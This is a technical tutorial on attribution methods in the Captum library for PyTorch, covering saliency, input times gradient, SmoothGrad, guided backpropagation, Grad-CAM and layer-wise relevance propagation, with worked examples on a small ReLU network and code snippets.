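# Attribution methods in Captum for PyTorch models: gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift

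## What an attribution score is and how Captum computes it

Captum is an open-source Python library for studying why neural networks written in PyTorch give the outputs they do. Most of its methods compute attribution scores, which are signed numbers that represent how much each feature of an input contributed to one output of the model. For example, every pixel gets a score when a network classifies a photograph as a cat, and floor area and year of construction each get one when a network estimates the price of a house. Different methods can give quite different scores for the same network and input, often because they measure different quantities.

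### Networks, targets and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers. For an image, the features are pixel intensities. For text, the model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and attribution methods usually work on these embeddings.

A neural network has layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. The activation function that matters most for attribution is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the layers would be equivalent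 to a single weighted sum, and each feature's share of the output would simply be its weight times its value. The weights and biases are set during training and stay fixed when attribution scores are computed, so only the input varies.

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target, which might be the logit for "cat" or the probability of "cat". The choice matters because a probability depends on every logit, so a patch of pixels can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the logit for "dog".

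The gradient is the list of rates at which the target changes as each feature changes slightly. If raising a feature by 0.001 raises the target by 0.003, the rate for that feature is about 3. PyTorch computes these rates by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. If a hidden neuron rises by 2 for every unit of a feature, and the target rises by 3 for every unit of that neuron, then the target rises by 6 per unit of the feature along that route. When several routes connect a feature to the target, their rates add up. At a ReLU the rate is 1 if the incoming number is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a neuron that is switched off contributes nothing to the gradient. One backward pass gives the rates for all features, which is a large part of why so many attribution methods start from gradients.

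### The attribution problem

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. A function F represents the network and maps n features to a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. For an input x = (x1, …, xn) and a baseline input x′, an attribution of the prediction at x relative to x′ is a vector (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). The same definition applies to outputs outside that range, such as a logit or a house price.

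Most classifiers have many outputs, and each output gets its own vector of attribution scores. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes this explicit by fixing a target output c before defining any scores. The same pixel can therefore count in favour of one class and against another.

Sundararajan and colleagues base their case for a baseline on how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A feature can't simply be left out of a network's input, because every input slot needs a number, so another input has to stand in for "no signal". Their paper uses a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, which does not correspond to any actual sentence. Other baselines are possible and can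 change the scores. Some methods use no baseline, but they measure something else.

The formal statement specifies that the answer is a list of n numbers but does not define "contribution". The methods differ in how they define it.

### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

A toy model from Ancona and colleagues shows how much can turn on the meaning of the word. Two investments, x1 and x2, grow over ten years into a total capital of

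C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2.

Say an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000. Which investment mattered more?

Sensitivity is how much C would move if an investment changed slightly. The sensitivities here are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher by a factor of almost ten, which is the right comparison for deciding where to put the next dollar. The contributions relative to a baseline of nothing invested are $105,000 and $10,000, so on that measure the first investment ranks higher by about the same factor. Both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", and argue that an explanation usually calls for global scores. Local scores suit tasks such as finding the smallest change to an input that would flip a prediction.

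Perturbation methods, such as feature ablation and occlusion, measure how the output changes when a feature is removed and the others stay fixed. They replace a feature or a patch of features with a baseline value, run the model again and record the difference. In the investment model, removal gives the same figures as contribution, $105,000 and $10,000, because neither investment's return depends on the other. Ancona and colleagues therefore count removal as a global measure too. Once a model contains ReLUs, removal and contribution can differ, even in a small network.

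### The example network

The following network, which Sundararajan and colleagues use as a test case for attribution methods, has two features, three ReLUs and a single output:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The network has a hidden layer of two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x2). The output neuron subtracts h2 from h1 and applies a last ReLU. Roughly, x1 raises the output once x1 passes 1, x2 lowers it, and the output cannot go below zero. The input to explain is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). A forward pass runs the network on an input, layer by layer, and takes four lines here. The two right-hand columns each show a pass with one feature set to its baseline value.

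| Step | Input (3, 1) | Baseline (0, 0) | x1 removed (0, 1) | x2 removed (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1) | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| h2 = ReLU(x2) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| h1 − h2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| g = ReLU(h1 − h2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

So g(3, 1) = 1 and g(0, 0) = 0, and the change to account for is 1.

Removing x1 changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Removing x2 changes it from 1 to 2, an effect of −1. The two effects sum to 0, even though removing both features lowers the output by 1. This happens because the last ReLU makes the effect of x2 depend on x1. At the actual value of x1, x2 lowers the output, but when x1 is zero, the output is already 0 and x2 makes no difference. Any method whose scores must add up to the full change of 1 has to divide this interaction between the two features,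 and there is more than one defensible way to do it.

### One call for every method

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, describe a library in which all the algorithms share one interface, so that a user can swap one for another and compare the results. The user first creates a method object from the model, then calls its `attribute` function with the inputs and, where the method needs them, the baselines and the target. For the example network the whole thing is short:

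```python
from torch import nn, tensor
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients

g = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(2, 2), nn.ReLU(),
                  nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False), nn.ReLU())
g[0].weight.data = tensor([[1., 0.], [0., 1.]])
g[0].bias.data = tensor([-1., 0.])
g[2].weight.data = tensor([[1., -1.]])

method = IntegratedGradients(g)
scores = method.attribute(tensor([[3., 1.]]),
                          baselines=tensor([[0., 0.]]), target=0)
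```

The first block of assignments sets the weights and biases by hand, though a real model would learn them in training. The last two statements use Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between the baseline and the input. Replacing `IntegratedGradients` with `DeepLift` would run a different algorithm with the same arguments.

The result has the same shape as the input, with one score per feature, as Captum's base class for attribution methods requires. The first dimension of the input indexes examples, so a user can score a whole batch in one call. The method object also accepts any function that wraps the model, which is useful when the model's output is not quite the number the user wants to explain.

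The `target` argument is an index into the model's output, usually the number of a class. Captum computes attributions for whatever value the model returns at that index, so `target=3` refers to a probability if the model ends in a softmax and to a logit if it does not. A model that returns a single number per example needs no target. If the user leaves out the `baselines` argument, Integrated Gradients uses zero for every feature without warning. Zero can be a good or poor way to represent a feature's absence, depending on the data. Captum's `Saliency` class, which returns gradients, has no `baselines` argument because measuring sensitivity doesn't involve a comparison input.

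Captum's project page shows Integrated Gradients applied to a toy network with three features, three hidden neurons and two outputs, using a baseline of zeros. The scores for the first example are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067. All three features lowered the target output, the second one most. The scores sum to −3.1486, which is the change in the target output from its baseline value of 1. Captum can also return a convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference it should equal, which is about 0.0000002 here.

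In the second example, the first feature scores exactly 0. It is safer to read this as no *net* contribution, although the project page explains a zero as no contribution. With the toy network's weights, the feature raises the target by 2 per unit through one hidden neuron and lowers it by 2 per unit through another, so the two effects cancel.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the attribution methods into three groups by what gets a score and what the score explains. Primary attribution scores the input features for an output of the model, as in the code above. Layer attribution scores the neurons of a chosen hidden layer for that output. In the example network, it would give h1 and h2 one score each. Neuron attribution scores the input features for the value of a hidden neuron, so it could divide the value h1 = 2 between x1 and x2. Many of the layer and neuron methods are small modifications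 of primary ones.

Methods across these groups also differ in how they compute scores. Gradient methods need a backward pass, so the model must be one that PyTorch can differentiate. Perturbation methods only run the model forward on altered inputs, which makes them easier to apply but much slower when there are many features.

### From the 2019 release to version 0.9.0

Facebook, now Meta, released Captum in 2019. The code repository dates from 27 August of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Version 0.1.0 followed around October, based on upload times at Anaconda, a distributor of Python packages. The library's name is Latin for comprehension. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* presented it as a tool for model developers troubleshooting unexpected outputs and for researchers comparing a new algorithm with existing ones. Its first algorithms included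 Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a layer method named conductance. Attribution toolkits already existed, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues judged their support for PyTorch insufficient.

Captum has since expanded beyond those algorithms. Version 0.7.0 added wrappers for attributing a language model's response to parts of its prompt, and version 0.8.0 added new ways to trace a prediction back to training examples, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. After version 0.8.0, the developers retired Captum Insights, the interactive visualisation tool that Facebook launched alongside the library.

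The current version of Captum is 0.9.0, which reached one of Anaconda's package channels in April 2026. It requires Python 3.10 or later and PyTorch 2.3 or later, and `pip install captum` installs it. Captum's *Getting Started* page still gives the minimum versions as Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.2, so the package's page on PyPI, the Python package index, is more reliable for requirements.

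## Plain gradients and input times gradient

The two simplest attribution methods in Captum are `Saliency`, which returns the gradient of the target at the input, and `InputXGradient`, which multiplies that gradient by the input. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, each needs only one forward and one backward pass per example and no baseline. Most of their errors come from relying on the gradient at a single point.

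### Saliency as a local linear model

Gradient maps of deep image classifiers go back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear class score, S(I) = w · I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixels. The size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

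S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

`Saliency` returns these coefficients. In the example network, all three ReLUs are on at (3, 1), so near that point the network computes x1 − x2 − 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). In a ReLU network, this linear formula is exact until a ReLU switches on or off. The formula and the network both give 0.5 at (2.5, 1), but at (1, 1) the formula gives −1 and the network gives 0.

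Simonyan and colleagues took a large gradient to mean that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions. Its gradients still carried enough information about where the object was to reach an error rate of 46.4%, allowing five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9%.

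Captum's `Saliency` returns absolute values by default, so the attributions for the example network are (1, 1) and don't show that x2 lowers the output. Passing `abs=False` keeps the signs. Simonyan and colleagues also used absolute values, and took the largest one across the colour channels of each pixel. Captum keeps the channels separate, so a user who wants one number per pixel has to combine them.

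How much the sign matters depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive gradient means evidence for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". For tabular data, such as the features of a house, users usually want to know the direction of an effect, which is lost when the default takes absolute values.

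Gradients also have units. A house-price model might have gradients of 2,000 dollars per square metre of floor area and 300 dollars per year of construction. Ranking floor area above year of construction because of these numbers makes little sense, since measuring area in square feet would reduce its gradient to about 186 dollars and reverse the ranking.

### Input times gradient and its hidden baseline

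Multiplying by the input removes the units problem. Captum's `InputXGradient` computes

score of xi = xi · ∂f/∂xi,

using the signed gradient. For a linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, this is wi·xi, exactly what the feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero. The scores sum to f(x) − f(0). In the investment model they are the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000.

For other models the product is an estimate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, the paper that Captum cites for this method, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, as an estimate of the effect of replacing every feature with zero:

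f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi.

Input times gradient has an implicit baseline of zero, even though the class has no `baselines` argument. It takes the slope at x and extends it back to zero to estimate the change in output, so the estimate gets worse the further the network is from linear between the two points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this an expansion around the origin, although the slope is taken at x.

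The error appears in the example network, where the scores 3 · 1 = 3 and 1 · (−1) = −1 sum to 2, although the output changed by only 1. The local formula x1 − x2 − 1 gives −1 at (0, 0), where the network gives 0, so the scores add up to a rise from −1 to 1. The extra 1 comes from the bias of −1 in the first hidden neuron. The score for x1 counts all three units of x1's value, but the first unit only brought the neuron to its threshold.

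Without that bias, the network would output 2 at (3, 1) and the scores would sum to that output. The same is true of any network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs with no biases. Such networks are an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that input times gradient satisfies completeness only for linear models, though most trained networks have biases.

The hidden baseline also means that a feature with the value zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Changing the encoding changes the scores. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same thing from different encodings, one with pixels from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but their input-times-gradient maps differ.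 In the example network, subtracting 3 from x1 before it enters the network and changing the bias from −1 to 2 to compensate leaves the output and gradient the same, but the score of x1 falls from 3 to 0.

Zero is a more natural baseline in some encodings than in others. Models of DNA usually represent each position by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the value for the letter that is present and sets the other three to zero.

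### Saturation

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has one feature. Its output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is negative, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Potts demonstrates this kind of failure with Captum in a course notebook. `InputXGradient` returns 0 for both test inputs, while Integrated Gradients returns 0 for one and 1 for the other.

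In this network, setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1, so removing the feature would reveal its effect. With two features, removal can fail too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example that amounts to 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with both inputs equal to 1. Either input alone brings the output to 1, so removing just one doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift give nonzero scores here because they compare the input with a baseline.

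### Discontinuity

The other failure occurs where a ReLU switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a single ReLU with a bias of −10, f(x) = ReLU(x − 10).

| x | Output | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

From the first row to the second, x rises by 0.2 and the output by 0.1, but the score rises by 10.1. The scores would sum to the output if the bias also got a score, of −10. `InputXGradient` scores only input features, so the user sees a score of 10.1 for an output of 0.1.

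Shrikumar and colleagues also found this jump in a trained network in the same 2017 paper. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted short patterns that two regulatory proteins bind to, and trained a network to detect them. They compared each pattern's total score with how well it matched the known binding pattern. Input times gradient scores rose suddenly at a certain match strength and barely differed among stronger matches, so some weak matches scored too high. On MNIST digits, however, input times gradient was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They interpret this to mean that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST. How much these effects distort the scores therefore depends on the network and the data.

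### Logits and probabilities as targets

The same image can produce different gradient maps depending on whether the target is a logit or a probability. Write Sk for the logit of class k and pk for its probability. The gradient of the probability of class c is

∂pc/∂xi = pc · (∂Sc/∂xi − Σk pk · ∂Sk/∂xi).

The bracket is the effect on the chosen logit minus the average effect on all logits, weighted by their probabilities. In a two-class model, if brightening a pixel raises the "cat" and "dog" logits equally, the pixel gets a positive score in the logit map for "cat" and zero in the probability map.

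Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A very confident prediction therefore has a tiny gradient at every pixel, which matters when a user compares scores across images.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits so that the scores of other classes would not affect the result. They also tried probabilities when generating images that maximise a class, but found the results less visually prominent. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods localise better with logits, but also that their results differ greatly between logits and probabilities.

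Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each logit. Suppose the logits are 2·x1 for "cat" and x2 for "dog". The gradient of the "cat" logit is (2, 0). Adding 10·x2 to both logits changes it to (2, 10), so x2 now looks like the strongest evidence for "cat", even though raising x2 still makes "cat" less probable.

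*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a large image classifier, whose logit heatmaps consistently highlight the upper left corner of the image. The heatmaps based on probabilities remain unchanged.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation for why ordinary networks produce such recognisable maps even though logit gradients can be arbitrary: each logit also acts as an implicit model of what images of its class look like. A logit can be treated as the log of an unnormalised probability density over images, and its gradient then points towards images more typical of the class. They tested the idea on small photographs by training networks to bring this implicit density closer to the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and did better in their tests of explanatory power, while training in the opposite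 direction made them worse. This supports the hypothesis, though they only conjecture that normal training also brings the density closer to the data by accident. If so, a logit map may show what makes a picture look like a typical cat, which is not quite the same as why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

There is a simple way to remove the ambiguity. For DeepLift scores computed on logits, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean score over all classes. The same correction works for gradients, because anything added to every logit is also added to their mean and cancels. In Captum, a user can apply it by wrapping the model:

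```python
def centred(x):
    logits = model(x)
    return logits - logits.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)

scores = Saliency(centred).attribute(x, target=3, abs=False)
```

In the cat and dog example, the gradient for "cat" is now (1, −0.5) both before and after the addition. The difference between two classes' logits is an even more direct target for explaining why the network preferred one class to the other.

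### NoiseTunnel and its three averages

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look grainy, with high scores on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with very small changes to the image. They gradually changed an image towards a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed substantially, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps.

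Captum implements this as `NoiseTunnel`, a wrapper that works with any of its attribution methods. Let Ai(x) be the score that the wrapped method gives feature i, and let ε1, …, εn be random draws of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The wrapper offers three ways of combining the scores:

- `smoothgrad`, the mean: Mi = (1/n) Σk Ai(x + εk)
- `smoothgrad_sq`, the mean of the squares: Qi = (1/n) Σk Ai(x + εk)²
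- `vargrad`, the variance: Vi = Qi − Mi²

Squaring discards the sign and gives extra weight to large scores. The variance measures how much a score changes near the input, which can be very different from how much the feature matters. For the example network with signed gradients, the three types give these scores for (x1, x2) as the number of samples grows:

| Noise σ | `smoothgrad` | `smoothgrad_sq` | `vargrad` |
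|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 1.0 | (0.76, −0.60) | (0.76, 0.60) | (0.18, 0.24) |

With little noise, nearly every sample keeps all three ReLUs on, so the gradient never changes and VarGrad gives both features zero. With more noise, some samples switch a ReLU off and the averages shrink.

By default, `NoiseTunnel` draws 5 samples with σ = 1.0, measured in the units of the input. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little further change beyond 50 samples. Captum's default noise is 100% of the range for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and roughly 23% after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which stretches the range to about 4.4 units. With only five samples, each averaged gradient in the example network would have to be a multiple of 0.2, and it would vary from run to run. Using 50 samples takes 50 times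 as much computation as a single map.

The wrapper passes any further arguments on to the method inside it. If that method is `Saliency`, it takes absolute values before the averaging unless the user asks otherwise:

```python
nt = NoiseTunnel(Saliency(model))
scores = nt.attribute(x, nt_type="smoothgrad", nt_samples=50,
                      stdevs=0.15, target=3, abs=False)
```

Sarpong and Commey explain that, with enough samples, the average of signed gradients is the gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model's output at x is the average output of the original model over noisy copies of x. Averaging absolute values does not give this gradient, because gradients that point in opposite directions no longer cancel.

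### What smoothing repairs

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy samples of the input, which fixes saturation only when the noise moves some samples to where the output still changes. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a sample has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers x by more than 1. With σ = 1, that happens in 16% of samples, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. With σ = 0.2, it happens about three times in ten million, so the score is practically zero.

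Averaging over noisy copies of the input smooths out the jump at a threshold, but the scores can still be far too large. For ReLU(x − 10) with σ = 1, averaging input times gradient gives about 5.4 at x = 10, where the output is 0, and about 15 at x = 15, where the output is 5. Averaging also doesn't remove the hidden zero baseline or the ambiguity of logits.

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the grain in gradient maps is an artefact or faithfully reflects how the network decides. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, present evidence that much of it comes from the network. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation functions bend, ranging from a gentle curve towards the corner of a ReLU. Networks with sharper bends had gradient maps with more fine detail. On their measure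 of this detail, a plain ReLU network scored 0.390, which SmoothGrad reduced to 0.286. A network with a rounded activation scored 0.202 without any smoothing of its maps.

On this view, SmoothGrad's map is cleaner because it explains a smoother function than the one the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure lost faithfulness by the change in detail. This loss is zero by definition for a plain gradient, so it measures how far SmoothGrad departs from the gradient but not which of the two is more useful. SmoothGrad removed 27% of the detail in the small ReLU network, but only about 6% in ResNet-50 and under 1% in a vision transformer, both larger pretrained models.

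Noise can also introduce errors. If a pixel is already close to the brightest possible value, adding noise often pushes it out of the valid range, where the network's behaviour is a poor guide to how it handles real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that this affects almost every SmoothGrad map and adjusts the sampling to reduce it.

Other recent work changes the network instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal and Alam, 2026) studies adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. This training made gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changed slightly, but it could also make them change more between inputs with the same prediction and nearly the same logits. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced this side effect, and 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more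 sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings measure how convincing the maps look to people, so they can't establish that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

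## Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Another way to get cleaner maps than the plain gradient is to change the backward pass without changing the network or the input. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how gradients pass back through ReLUs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative at every layer with a rule for dividing up the output. Grad-CAM keeps the ordinary gradient but stops at a late layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger patterns. Captum's versions of all four work without a baseline.

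### Three ways through a ReLU

The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the target and carries it towards the input. Ordinary backpropagation sets the signal to zero at every ReLU whose forward input was negative. Deconvolution ignores the forward input and sets the signal to zero at a ReLU if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation sets it to zero if either the forward input or the signal is negative.

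| Forward input | Signal from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example network at (3, 1), all three ReLUs are on and the ordinary gradient is (1, −1). Under every rule, the signal of 1 passes back through the last ReLU and splits into 1 for h1 and −1 for h2. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation then block the −1, so both give (1, 0), scoring x2 at 0 even though removing it would double the output.

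Blocking negative signals can also hide a feature that raises the target. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 0.5 is 1 because increasing x shrinks the ReLU output, which the network subtracts. The signal arriving at the ReLU during the backward pass is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives x a score of 0.

Deconvolution's rule also doesn't use the forward pass, so it gives (1, 0) for every input to the example network, even (0, 5). At that input the output is 0, and small changes to either feature leave it at 0.

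In Captum the two methods are `GuidedBackprop` and `Deconvolution`. According to Captum's comparison table, they only make sense for models with ReLUs. In a model with a different activation function, they return the ordinary gradient. They also use the ordinary gradient at ReLUs written as function calls instead of `nn.ReLU` modules, because Captum attaches its rules to modules.

### Maps that redraw the image

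Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, while the plain gradient looks grainy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the crispness comes largely from the image itself. They start with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random, so it has learned nothing about any class. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to patches that resemble its pattern of weights.

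For each image patch, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded, each weighted by the signal it receives from the class score. A filter responds only if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the average of the responding filters looks like the patch. Under the ordinary gradient, the signals are positive or negative at random, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, which prevents this cancellation. With enough filters, the attribution map approaches the input image, whichever target class the user picks.

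Small filters make this easy because each patch has few numbers to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand 3 × 3 filters with three colour channels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random network without convolutions gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Deconvolution gives noise in this random network because it averages over all the filters, not just those that responded. It recovers the picture if the network contains max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The largest value usually comes from a filter that responded, so max-pooling largely makes up for the missing forward test.

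After training, the filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map, leaving a partial reconstruction. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a trained image classifier. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed far more than the guided or deconvolution maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, and the other two hardly changed.

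The argument is weaker for trained networks than for random ones, because it relies on an observation about VGG-16's weights instead of a theorem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which maps from modified backward passes represent the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each input. It also notes that people have used such maps to find spurious correlations. Under either explanation, a guided backpropagation map is a poor measure of how much each pixel mattered for one class. Sarpong and Commey use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails tests with randomised weights.

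### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores positions in a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each filter in the layer produces a channel, which is a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and S for the target. Captum's documentation describes the steps in words, and as formulas they are:

1. Compute the gradient ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ at every position of every channel.
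2. Average it over each channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Weight the activations and sum over the channels: Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Apply a ReLU, which keeps only positive evidence: max(Mᵢⱼ, 0).
5. Upsample the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at the top left, on a cat's ear, and an average gradient of 0.5 for "cat". Another has an activation of 3 at the bottom right, on a bone, and an average gradient of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the map highlights only the ear.

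```python
from captum.attr import LayerGradCam, LayerAttribution

gradcam = LayerGradCam(model, model.layer4)
coarse = gradcam.attribute(x, target=3, relu_attributions=True)
heatmap = LayerAttribution.interpolate(coarse, (224, 224))
```

Captum's documentation includes the ReLU in its description of `LayerGradCam`, but the class applies it only if the user sets `relu_attributions=True`. Otherwise, the output keeps negative scores, which can be useful.

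The grid is coarse. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers have 7 × 7 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each score covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Upsampling only blurs the borders between the squares. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the averaging in step 2 suits them less well because a pattern can count for the class in one place and against it in another, and the average hides both effects.

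ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the logits. The gradient is therefore the same at every position of a channel, so step 2 loses no information. The values before the ReLU then add up to the logit minus its bias, and each value is its position's contribution to the logit. This is not guaranteed for other layers or architectures.

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer whose positions correspond to positions in the image, so it can't be used on the example network or on most models of tabular data.

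Guided Grad-CAM, available as `GuidedGradCam`, multiplies the upsampled Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation scores, pixel by pixel. It is meant to combine the fine detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's ability to tell classes apart. However, nearly all the information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. A sharply drawn ear in the product is evidence that the network used something in that region, but the outline would probably look much the same for another class.

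### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the value of the target and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle behind the method, conservation, which is that the relevance in every layer should sum to the output being explained.

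Conservation doesn't say who gets what, so LRP needs a rule for each kind of layer. Take a neuron j that computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ. The epsilon rule gives input i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The bias also receives a share, as if it were an extra neuron with the value 1. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. A ReLU passes relevance on unchanged.

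At (3, 1) the example network outputs 1. The last sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives −1. The sum inside h1 is 3 − 1 = 2, so x1 receives 3 and the bias receives −1. The −1 at h2 goes to x2. The input scores are therefore (3, −1), which add up to the output of 1 when the bias's −1 is included.

Input times gradient also gave (3, −1), because it agrees with the epsilon rule in any network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, as long as ε is negligible (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019, *When Explanations Lie*). If we write the relevance of each neuron as its value times some factor m, the epsilon rule becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼmⱼ, so the factors are propagated backwards exactly as gradients are. The epsilon rule therefore has the same problems with saturation and thresholds as input times gradient, though it makes the bias's share explicit.

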